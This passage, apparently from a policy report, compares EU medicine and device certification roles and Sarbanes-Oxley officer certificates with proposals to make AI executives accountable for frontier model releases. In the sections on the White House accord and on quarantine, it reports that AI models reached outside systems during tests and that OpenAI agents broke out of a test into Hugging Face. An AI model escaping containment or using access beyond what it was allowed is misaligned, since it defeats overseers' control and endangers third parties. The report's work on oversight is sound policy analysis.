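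Any of these ideas that Congress does not pass by January will face a new Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier model safety, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry and has preferred to let it regulate itself.

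### Six signatures at the White House

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
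- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. It creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

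The accord's signers promised future actions and did not certify that anything was already true, so nobody could have shown on the day of signing that one of them had made a false statement. The accord also does not require a new signature when a company launches a model, so an executive could honour every layer of it without ever stating whether a particular model was fit for release.

Press coverage leaves it unclear who answers for OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company's president, Greg Brockman, among the signatories, whereas Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also signed. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November in a scandal unrelated to model safety and returned 11 days later. During those 11 days it would have been hard to say whether his promise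 bound him, his successor or the company. Laws that require a certificate usually settle this by attaching the duty to an office, so whoever holds that office must sign.

Scott Kupor, a member of the federal AI Task Force, has claimed that the accord has "real legal teeth" for directors. He could plausibly be right. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors breach their duties if, in bad faith, they fail to set up a system for reporting serious risks or they ignore its warnings. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim against directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. Directors of an AI company that promised a safety committee and never created one could face a similar claim. If the committee existed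 and ignored an auditor's warning, the warning would be strong evidence against its members.

But shareholders would bring this claim on the company's behalf, so an injured member of the public could not use it. The shareholders would also have to prove bad faith, which courts rarely find. The duty exists with or without the accord, which would at most be evidence of what directors knew they should be doing. Because the committee is supposed to be independent, outside directors would be more exposed than the chief executives who signed the accord and run the launches. Kupor's phrase fits a director who ignores repeated warnings much better than an executive who makes one bad decision to release.

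Critics doubt that the companies will keep the promise. After senators questioned Huang in December, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said his conduct showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to legislate. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Her point applies particularly to the accord's third layer, because an auditor who cannot tell why a model behaves as it does can check that a company followed its procedures but will have trouble judging whether they were enough.

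### Calls to make executives personally liable

The strongest call for personal liability in 2026 came from an investor in Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026), who cofounded the hair supplement company Nutrafol, argues that fines on companies are "just another line item", while executives can make billions from decisions that put everyone else at risk. He says that being personally legally responsible for a supplement company kept him awake at night, made him worry about risks missing from the safety checklist, and made him want to hear about problems early, before his staff could smooth them over.

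His experience is useful evidence about one founder's state of mind, but he is recalling a company that did well, and his account doesn't show whether executives in general behave better under such rules. His liability also didn't depend on a signature. Under American food and drug law, a responsible manager can be criminally liable without proof that he intended any wrong. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in United States v. Park (1975), in which the president of a supermarket chain was convicted over food that rodents had contaminated in a company warehouse. The manager can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

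Tsetis proposes something less strict. He accepts that nobody can guarantee an AI system is safe, and would punish leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. Hiding a problem is close to signing a false certificate, since a signed denial would be the best evidence of it. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system could be an offence whether or not anyone signed. Underfunding is the hardest to turn into a rule, because a court would have to decide how much safety research is enough, and a chief executive can nearly always show that the budget rose. Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

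The economist Dean Baker has also called for personal liability. The harshest version is the Sanders-Casar bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) compares its maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense for a ban, which makes building the system a crime. It is less helpful for models that a company may lawfully release if it has been careful enough, which are the ones where a certificate might be useful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass.

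### What a stock listing adds

Tsetis points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be held personally responsible. This is partly because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to each sign a certificate for its periodic reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been publicly listed for years, so Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg already sign such certificates. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies when they built their first frontier models, so this requirement did not apply to them. A private developer becomes subject to it when it goes public, whatever Congress decides about AI.

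The certificate can cover safety, but only through what the company tells investors. Suppose an annual report said that the company tests every frontier model for biological risks before release, and the chief executive knew it had skipped the tests on its latest model. Her certificate would cover that statement, and she could be in serious legal trouble if the skipped tests mattered to investors. If the report never mentioned testing, the skipped tests would matter only if leaving them out made the rest of the report misleading. Lawyers who draft these reports therefore have a reason to describe safety work in general terms and to list catastrophic misuse as a risk.

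The filings are also timed to a company's fiscal year rather than its model launches. American public companies file three quarterly reports and one annual report a year, so a model released the day after a filing could be in use for about three months before the company's chief executive had to sign the next one.

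## How does a Qualified Person release a batch of medicine?

A company may not sell a batch of medicine in the European Union until a named professional, the Qualified Person (QP), has certified it. The certificate is therefore tied to the product, unlike a company's certificates to investors, which follow the fiscal year. The role dates from a 1975 directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets out the QP's present duties, and the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) explains how to perform them. *Annex 16* is part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the rules on how factories must make and check medicines.

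### Who can be a Qualified Person

Whatever their seniority, a QP needs a university degree, normally of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, including toxicology and microbiology. The candidate then needs two years of practical experience in analysing and testing medicines at licensed manufacturers, though a five-year degree shortens this by a year and a six-year degree by 18 months. Under Annex 16, QPs should also keep up their training and know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility.

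A chief executive without this background cannot sign, but an owner who holds the manufacturing licence and meets the conditions may act as the company's Qualified Person.

To get a manufacturing licence, the company must have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal and give that person the means to do the job. If it replaces a QP unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately. This makes it harder to quietly remove a QP for refusing to sign, although the QP still depends on the company for pay.

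Britain kept the role after leaving the EU. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* make the QP responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch according to the rules. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2025* tells QPs to bring the code to the attention of senior management, including the chief executive where practical, so that these managers know what the law requires of a QP.

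The QP is responsible for each batch, while the company that holds the marketing authorisation (the permission to sell the medicine) bears ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime.

### One batch of tablets

Suppose a company presses 500 mg paracetamol tablets in Portugal, using an active substance from India. A contractor in Poland packs them into blisters for sale in Germany, and the Portuguese company's QP has to certify the finished batch.

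Only a QP may certify a batch. Annex 16 requires her to personally ensure three things: that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in a register. The annex lists 21 further tasks that she may delegate to trained staff or outside firms, though she remains responsible for them. She has to rely on the company's quality system for much of this, and she should have continuing assurance that it is reliable.

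The batch record is the factory's account of how it made the batch, including the materials, weights, machine settings and checks. The Qualified Person may delegate its review. The reviewer confirms that the record is complete, that the right people have signed it and that the operators made every required check.

The QP may also leave supplier audits to others. The company must audit the makers and distributors of its active substance, or hire someone to do so. The QP must be able to see the audit reports, and she should know the outcome of any audit with a critical impact on quality before she signs. The Indian authorities must normally also confirm in writing that the plant making the substance meets standards at least equivalent to the EU's.

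Next, the laboratory tests samples against the registered specification, the list of tests and limits that the regulator approved with the marketing authorisation. EU rules normally require the amount of active substance at manufacture to be within 5% of the labelled amount, so a sample that averaged 540 mg would fail. The QP may also delegate this work, but the laboratory must investigate any result outside the limits before she can certify the batch.

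The rules are stricter for medicines made outside the EU. If the company had imported finished tablets from India, a laboratory in an EU country would have had to analyse them again, because the EU waives this only where it has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. Once the QP had signed the control reports, the batch would have needed no further testing in other EU countries.

The Polish packer has its own QP, who signs a confirmation that the packaging followed good manufacturing practice and the terms of the contract. This resembles sub-certification, in which a subordinate signs a statement that a more senior signer relies on, except that the Polish QP is a peer with the same qualifications. A QP who gives a confirmation takes responsibility for the work it covers. The QPs must also agree in writing how to divide their responsibilities, including who assesses the effect of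 anything that goes wrong.

Say the drying oven in Portugal ran a few degrees too hot for twenty minutes. Annex 16 allows the QP to consider certifying the batch if the deviation was unexpected and the ingredients, packaging and tablets all still meet their registered specifications. The company has to investigate thoroughly, correct the cause and conclude from a risk assessment that the effect on the batch is negligible. It should also consider adding the batch to its stability programme, which tests stored samples over time. Other staff can investigate, but the QP has to know about the deviation and take it into account. She can't use this provision if the tablets fail their specification, or if managers planned the deviation, for example by deciding in advance to skip a step.

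Finally, she certifies the batch in the register, which inspectors may examine for at least five years. The model certificate in Annex 16 lists the product, batch number and destination country. In it she states that all manufacturing stages were "carried out in full compliance" with good manufacturing practice and the marketing authorisation, and adds her name, signature and the date.

That statement is about how the batch was made and checked, not whether paracetamol is safe or will cure anyone's headache. It has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", so if a supplier fooled her with forged records, it is still untrue. "Full compliance" is also stronger than the rules behind it, because they let her use the same words for the batch from the overheated oven. Anyone drafting a certificate for a complicated product will face this problem, because small failures are routine and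 the wording has to allow for them.

Until the Qualified Person signs, the tablets stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and physical or electronic barriers keep them out of saleable stock. The company may not sell the batch without her certificate, though the certificate doesn't oblige it to sell. Under California's SB 1047, by contrast, an officer's refusal to sign would not have kept a model off the market.

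### When a certified batch turns out to be bad

The directive leaves most of the consequences to national governments. They must make sure that QPs do their duties, through either administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may also suspend a QP temporarily as soon as proceedings begin, before anyone has proved a breach, which is a serious sanction for someone whose livelihood is signing certificates.

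Criminal liability depends on national law. In Germany, anyone who puts an unsafe medicine on the market can face up to three years in prison, or up to one year if they were negligent. Neither offence requires a false signature, but a QP's entry in the register would help prosecutors establish who released the batch.

The batch number makes a recall possible. One stated purpose of Annex 16 is to make the QPs and records behind a defective batch easy to identify. Investigators must first establish that the batch is defective. The British medicines regulator's *Guide to Defective Medicinal Products* (MHRA, 2026) asks a qualified healthcare professional to classify the incident, because suspected defects and suspected side effects go through different channels. A known side effect of a correctly made tablet would not be the QP's failure.

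In one British case, the fraud lay further back, in the data supplied to the regulator. According to Health Tech World's *Company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data*, the regulator began investigating the manufacturer Kappin in 2008, after reports that its thyroid medicine Evotrox did not stay stable for its full shelf life. Kappin, where Kamlesh Vaghjiani was then quality assurance manager, continued to submit falsified data during the enquiry. Vaghjiani later pleaded guilty to two charges of falsifying data, and a London court gave him concurrent prison sentences of eight and seven months, suspended for 18 months. The MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data* describes the case as the first successful British prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly supplying false data to obtain a marketing authorisation.

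The charges concerned the data behind the licence, so we can learn little from the case about how courts treat a false batch certificate. But it does show how much a certificate depends on other people's honesty. A QP checking a batch of Evotrox against its licence would have used a shelf life based on false data, and she could have discovered this only from the continuing stability tests.

A harmful batch can also receive an accurate certificate when nobody has lied. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling blood pressure medicines that contained valsartan from the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai. After the company changed its manufacturing process in 2012, the valsartan was contaminated with NDMA, a probable human carcinogen that routine tests had not detected. The European Medicines Agency initially estimated one extra case of cancer for every 5,000 patients who took the highest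 dose daily for seven years. Before the recall, a QP could have certified a contaminated batch with complete records and every test result within its limits.

For the same reason, a count of recalls would be a poor measure of how well QPs do their job. Figures on action against individual QPs would be more useful, but regulators' published lists don't necessarily include them. The MHRA's *Suspended List* (2024) names companies and a hospital trust whose licences the MHRA had suspended, but no individuals. One entry, for example, records the partial suspension of a manufacturing licence held by Bristol Laboratories, but does not show whether a QP had signed something false, missed something or objected and been overruled. There is therefore little evidence of how much QPs take care because of the threat of punishment rather than because of training or professional pride.

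### What the new EU rules change

On 25 November 2026, the European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law that will replace the 2001 directive (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). A summary on Mondaq put full application in late 2028, but it was written when adoption was still expected in the summer.

The reform keeps the QP. It moves the qualification requirements to an annex, but *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says this does not really help companies find candidates. The larger change is for medicines that a company partly makes or tests at scattered sites, for example close to patients. In the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), the QP of a central site takes responsibility for the work at these smaller sites, which don't need their own manufacturing licences.

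The text requires that the QP have access to the smaller sites' premises, electronic systems and documents, and that the company prove she has the resources to supervise them. She must also confirm in writing that the company has audited each site. If a problem there affects the quality or safety of a medicine, she and the company that holds the marketing authorisation must both inform the regulators without undue delay, so a QP who knows about such a problem can't leave it to her employer to report.

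For some products, including certain vaccines and medicines made from blood, governments may also have an official laboratory examine samples from each batch before release. The compromise text gives the laboratory 30 days, or 60 if it needs them. The American AI Security Act would give a government agency the same time to review a model. Under Annex 16, a QP must still certify a batch that the state has tested.

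### How much of this an AI release has

A QP can certify a batch because other people have already done much of the work. The table compares the conditions that certification depends on with those for a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Batch of tablets | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Approved by a regulator | Mostly written by the developer |
| Repeatable tests | Set methods and limits | Yes for fixed benchmarks, much less so for expert attacks |
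| Product stays as tested | Sealed packs with a shelf life | Exact copies of the model, but changing tools and safeguards |
| Quarantine | Locked or labelled stock | Restricted access, which can fail during testing |
| Recall | By batch number | Quick for a hosted model, impossible for published copies |
| Qualified signer | Degree, experience and professional duties | No recognised equivalent |

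The most important difference is that a QP has an approved specification to check against. Before a QP certifies any batch, a regulator has granted the medicine a marketing authorisation, which means it has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks and has approved the way the company will make it. The QP then decides only whether the batch matches what the regulator approved. Nobody outside OpenAI had made the equivalent decision about Astra, so a new frontier model is closer to a new medicine than to another batch of an old one. If a law copied the QP's certificate but not the marketing authorisation, the signer could certify only that the company had followed its own safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require an opinion from an outside verifier, which is closer to the regulator's decision.

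Some claims are easier to test than others. A second laboratory that follows the registered method should find nearly the same amount of paracetamol in the same batch, and a second team could likewise rerun a fixed benchmark. But when experts try to break a model's safeguards, the result depends on their skill and time, and their failure doesn't show that more skilled people would also fail.

A model is easier to certify than a batch of tablets in one respect, because a developer can release an exact copy of the model it tested. Laboratories destroy the tablets they test, so a few have to stand for the whole batch. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and an inspector could check that the released model's fingerprint matched. The fingerprint would not cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model.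 Annex 16 makes the QP responsible for ensuring that someone has assessed the impact of any change to manufacturing or testing, and a developer would need a similar rule for each new tool it connects to the model.

Quarantine is less reliable for AI agents than for tablets, because agents can get out of a test on their own, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Recall can work better for AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within minutes, whereas a drug company must trace boxes through wholesalers and pharmacies. But if the developer has published the weights, it cannot get the copies back. Withdrawing a drug or a model does not undo harm that has already happened.

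There is also no agreement on who would be qualified to sign. Astra's risks involve biology, computer security and the model's behaviour, and few people know all three in the detail expected of a QP under Annex 16. Medicines law handles divided expertise through confirmations, in which each QP takes responsibility for a stage of the work. OpenAI's separate owners for biological and cyber risk could each sign for the tests in their own field. Before launch, whoever certified the release would have to agree with them in writing on who assesses a failed test or a weakness that crosses both fields.

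## What does the responsible person at a medical device maker answer for?

The European Union regulates medical devices, which range from sticking plasters to pacemakers, separately from medicines. A device maker must also have a named expert, the person responsible for regulatory compliance. She must ensure that the company checks its products, keeps its documents accurate, monitors its devices after sale and reports accidents. Unlike a Qualified Person, she does not certify each batch.

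The post comes from article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which has applied since May 2021. A parallel article in a companion regulation covers in vitro diagnostics, such as influenza and HIV tests. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation* (2023) covers both articles. The group is made up of member state representatives, and its advice does not bind the courts.

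### Who can hold the post

A candidate can qualify with a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus at least a year of professional experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. A candidate without a degree needs four years of that experience. A maker of custom devices, which are built for one patient, may instead appoint someone with two years' experience in a relevant field of manufacturing.

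These requirements are easier to meet than those for a Qualified Person, who must have studied subjects such as toxicology. A lawyer with a year in a device company's regulatory department could hold the post without scientific training.

The Coordination Group expects the responsible person's experience to be recent, substantial and related to EU rules. In December 2023 it added that handling documents as an administrator and shadowing regulatory staff would not be enough. The company must collect evidence of her qualifications, which inspectors may ask to see. It must also enter her name and contact details in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and correct the entry within a week if she leaves.

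The responsible person must normally be an employee, and each company in a corporate group that is legally a manufacturer needs its own. Micro and small enterprises, with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, may use an outside consultant, who must be "permanently and continuously at their disposal". The Coordination Group interprets this as being able to do the work and respond in good time, not being on call day and night.

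A manufacturer outside the EU also has an authorised representative inside it, and that representative needs a responsible person too. The same person can't fill both roles, even if the two companies belong to one group. A small manufacturer and its representative also can't hire consultants from the same firm for the role. The Coordination Group's reason is that the representative should add a second level of scrutiny.

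### An insulin pump, from trial to accident

Suppose a Danish company with 200 employees is developing an insulin pump. Before the company tries the pump on patients in a clinical investigation, its responsible person must ensure that it issues a signed statement. In it, the company declares that the pump meets the EU's general safety and performance requirements, except in the respects that the trial is investigating, and that it has taken every precaution to protect participants in those respects.

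With this wording, the company makes a firm claim about what it already knows and promises precautions for what it is still trying to find out. But "every precaution" is stricter than reasonable care, and a company that had left out even one costly safeguard would have trouble defending the statement. The signer may also be a "natural or legal person", so no individual has to make the statement.

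The responsible person must ensure that the company checks the pump's conformity before release, following its own quality system. She need not inspect every pump. The Coordination Group suggests that she audit or sample the records to see whether staff ran all the planned tests and whether the test reports are valid under the current standards. If engineers have changed the pump's software since the last test, she should check whether the technical documentation reflects the change. The group warns that a document can be in the file without meeting the rules, so she may also need to assess its content.

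She is also responsible for keeping that documentation and the EU declaration of conformity up to date. The declaration is the manufacturer's formal statement that the device meets the law.

After the launch, she must ensure that the company carries out its surveillance duties. She may assess whether the system for collecting complaints and performance data works well enough to reveal a problem with the pumps. If a pump delivers too much insulin and a patient dies, she must ensure that the company reports it within ten days. The limit is two days for a serious public health threat and 15 for less severe incidents. She is also responsible for reports on safety recalls and worrying trends.

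### How this differs from releasing a batch

| Question | Qualified Person | Person responsible for regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|
| What does she sign before a sale? | A certificate for each batch | Nothing for each batch or unit |
| May she delegate the checks? | Most of them, but not the certification | Yes, since her duty is to ensure that the company does them |
| Can the company sell without her? | Not without her certificate | It must have one, but needs no signature from her |
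| What does she do after the sale? | Mainly helps with defects and recalls | Oversees surveillance and incident reports |

The regulation requires the declaration of conformity to include the name, function and signature of the person who signs it, who does not have to be the responsible person. The declaration covers a type of device, not each unit. For most devices above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments have approved to assess devices.

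A prosecutor with a false batch certificate can start by asking whether one sentence was true. The responsible person makes no such statement, so a case against her would have to show that she failed to do her job. Investigators would look at which records she sampled, what she asked for and what she did when the answers were poor. A failure like this is harder to prove than a lie, but her duty also covers problems that can occur even when every certificate is true. If she never set up a check on complaints about the pump, she has failed in her duty, even if every document the company signed at launch was accurate.

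### Who answers when the duties are not met

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the manufacturer remains responsible for demonstrating that its devices conform, while the responsible person remains responsible for the activities in article 15. That article does not set a penalty. The regulation leaves penalties to the member states and requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the personal consequences for the responsible person depend on national law. An injured patient would normally sue the manufacturer.

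The responsible person could still be liable under general criminal law. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of the head of internal audit at Berlin's street-cleaning company for aiding fraud by omission. He knew the company was overcharging property owners and did not stop it. The court added that compliance officers will normally have a similar duty to prevent crimes connected with the business. The case did not involve medical devices, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning would extend to a responsible person who stayed silent about a dangerous one.

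### Protection from the employer

Article 15 forbids a manufacturer from disadvantaging the responsible person for doing her job properly, whether or not she is an employee. The Coordination Group gives dismissal and other penalties as examples of disadvantage.

The Poly Implant Prothèse scandal in France shows why such protection might matter. The company filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the material when inspectors were due. In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted the founder and four other managers, including the head of quality, of fraud. An honest head of quality in such a company has to choose between her job and the patients' safety. Protection makes that choice easier, though it would not stop a head of quality who was willing to take part in the fraud.

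The rule does not entitle a responsible person to get her job back or require the employer to prove that it dismissed her for some other reason. EU whistleblower law does shift the burden of proof to the employer, but only if she qualifies as a whistleblower. A consultant is in a weaker position, because a client can let the contract run out without giving a reason. The company must record the change of responsible person in Eudamed but need not explain it.

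To do her job, she also needs to know what is happening. The Coordination Group advises manufacturers to give her all the information she needs but to involve her "in the processes it deems relevant", which lets the company choose the processes. If she can't meet her obligations, the group advises her to tell the manufacturer but doesn't advise her to tell the regulator. EU data protection law is stronger on this point. It requires many organisations to have a data protection officer who reports directly to the highest level of management, and it bars them from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing the job.

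### What the role looks like in practice

The guidance suggests that regulators worry about appointments in name only. The 2023 warning about administrators and shadowing would have been unnecessary if every company appointed someone with real expertise. The ban on consultants from the same firm serving both manufacturer and representative guards against a second check that exists only on paper. Neither shows how common such appointments are.

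Much of the industry can outsource the post. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies. About 90% are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. The Coordination Group sets no limit on how many clients a consultant may serve, so one person could presumably hold the post at a dozen small firms. Such a consultant may know the rules better than an employee who works on one device, but she is less likely to hear informally about a worrying test result.

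Smaller companies complain about the cost of the device rules as a whole. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) attributes longer certification times, higher compliance costs and reduced availability of some devices to duplicated and disproportionate requirements. It also credits the rules with raising safety standards. These findings concern the whole regime, so they can't show whether the responsible person prevents accidents.

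Comparing accident rates in Great Britain and the EU would reveal little about what the responsible person contributes. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* confirms that neither Great Britain's current device rules nor its planned new ones include a similar post, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. But Great Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark without further checks until June 2030, so many British patients use devices from companies that have a responsible person.

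### What the Commission would change

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules by removing the list of required degrees and years of experience, so that a manufacturer would need only someone with "the requisite expertise in the field of medical devices". Micro and small firms would still need to have that person at their disposal, but no longer permanently and continuously. This second change would not cover medium-sized firms, although official summaries describe it as relief for them too. The Danish pump maker, with 200 employees, would still have to employ someone. The Commission did not propose changing the rule against disadvantaging the responsible person.

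The UK government expects the looser criteria to make it easier for companies to fill the post, and it is probably right. But they would also make it harder to know whether an appointment is good enough. At present a company can show an inspector a diploma and a CV. Under the new wording, the company and the inspector could disagree over what expertise a pump maker needs, and a small company without a legal department might prefer the old list.

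The proposal would also reduce outside checks. Where no safety problems have arisen, notified bodies would need to carry out surveillance audits only every two years, and they would make unannounced visits only for a specific reason. In its *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC opposes the limit on unannounced visits. With fewer visits, more would depend on the company's own expert, while the law would become vaguer about who that expert should be.

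The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was due to vote at its 14–17 December session, followed by negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The UK government expected adoption in the second quarter of 2027.

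The Commission would delete a clause that confirms patients' right to claim compensation for injuries from defective devices and requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* reported in July that the Parliament's draft would restore the clause.

### A protected compliance officer for AI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to the responsible person among frontier AI developers, but the company created the post and could abolish it. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to assess whether a developer's senior safety staff have real authority, but it would not specify their qualifications or forbid retaliation against them. A law based on article 15 would go further by requiring the developer to appoint a qualified person, register her name, give her a list of duties and not punish her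 for performing them.

For GPT-6 Astra, the responsible person would have checked before release that OpenAI had run every test in its protocol on the version it was about to ship. Each time OpenAI connected the model to a new tool, she would have checked that the documents described the change. She would also have overseen misuse monitoring and incident reporting. A chief executive is unlikely to do this work herself, and her signature on launch day would not cover what happened three months later.

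The officer would also make it riskier for the chief executive to sign carelessly. Like the staff reports under SB 53, a memo from the officer about a missing test would be evidence of what the chief executive knew. Protection from dismissal matters because an officer who expects to lose her job over a memo may not write it.

Article 15 also covers the period before release, which most AI proposals leave out. Under a rule like the one for insulin pump trials, OpenAI would have needed a signed statement about the precautions protecting outsiders before it began the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Companies run far more AI tests than clinical trials, so such a rule would have to apply only to dangerous tests.

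The officer's role could not replace a signature from the chief executive, because article 15 gives her no explicit power to stop a launch and she makes no claim to the public about the product. If the law required only an officer, a chief executive could overrule her and still leave her to take the blame. A chief executive who also served as the officer would be checking her own decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a data protection officer may not hold another post in which she decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. By the same reasoning, whoever sets the launch date should not also check whether the company is ready.

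A law that required both people could also require the officer to send her findings to the chief executive and the board before launch, and the company to explain to the regulator if it replaced her. It could also adopt the rule for foreign device makers. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, would then need its own expert, who could not be the person who checked the model in California.

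## What do chief executives certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?

The European rules for medicines and medical devices assign duties to specialists. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts, has instead required signatures from the chief executive and the chief financial officer, whether or not they know much about accounting. That is long enough to show what a chief executive's signature can cover and how often the authorities act when it is false.

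### Why Congress acted

The energy trader Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after hiding losses and debts, partly in partnerships that its finance chief ran. Jeffrey Skilling, who had resigned as chief executive that August, told Congress that he was not an accountant and had believed the company was financially strong when he left. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which turned a loss into a reported profit. Its former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, later testified that he had not known about this.

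Two days after WorldCom's admission, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the top officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Of the 695 companies with a deadline in mid-August, 631 met it. By then, President George W. Bush had signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made certification a permanent requirement for listed companies of every size.

Juries convicted both Skilling and Ebbers of fraud without a certificate under the new act. A chief executive who knew the accounts were false was already committing a crime. The certificate was more useful against one who had avoided finding out, because it made reading the report and checking the company's controls part of the job.

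### The six points of section 302

Section 302 of the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* sets out what a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in every annual and quarterly report. Suppose a machinery maker has recorded $40 million of sales that its customers never agreed to.

1. **The officer has reviewed the report.** This is a process claim, and an investigator can check it. The lawyer Cydney Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive signed a filing and its certificate without reading either.
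2. **The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading.** A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important, as investors would the $40 million. The ban on misleading omissions also catches statements that are literally true but evasive. The words "based on the officer's knowledge" make this a belief claim.
3. **The accounts "fairly present" the company's finances.** This point has the same knowledge qualifier. The SEC interprets it as more than compliance with accounting rules, so an officer cannot defend a misleading picture by showing that each entry was technically allowed.
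4. **The officers are responsible for internal controls and have evaluated them.** Internal controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as matching every recorded sale to a signed order. The officers certify that they designed the controls so that important information reaches them, tested them within 90 days before the report, and put their conclusions in it. (The SEC's rules now tie the evaluation to the end of the reporting period.)
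5. **The officers have disclosed weaknesses and fraud.** They must tell the outside auditors and the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, about every significant deficiency in the controls. They must also disclose any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls, however small. If a sales manager forged one $5,000 order, the officers who knew would have to report it.
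6. **The report describes significant changes in the controls since the evaluation,** including any repairs.

The fourth point is not limited to what the officer knows, so an officer who never evaluated the controls cannot excuse herself by saying she thought they worked. But she does not have to certify that they worked. If the machinery maker's controls failed to catch the false sales, she can sign truthfully as long as the report says the controls were ineffective.

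In practice, the officers rely on signed assurances from subordinates, which EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) describes as central to the quarterly process. The act bars companies from weakening the certificate by reincorporating abroad.

### The criminal certificate

Section 906 requires the same two officers to certify in a separate written statement that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. A Justice Department letter in the Congressional Record (2003) credits Senator Joe Biden as the section's primary author.

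The penalties depend on the signer's mental state. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the statute's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If she does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. The statute does not define the difference, but courts usually take "willfully" to mean that a person knew her conduct was unlawful. An executive who knows that she is signing a false report can seldom plausibly claim that she thought it was legal, so prosecutors have considerable discretion over which offense to charge.

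Neither tier covers carelessness. The statement is not limited to what the officer knows, so an officer deceived by her staff may well sign something untrue, but she commits no crime by doing so. Despite the provision's title, its penalties apply to officers who certify falsely, not to those who refuse to certify.

### Who checks the controls

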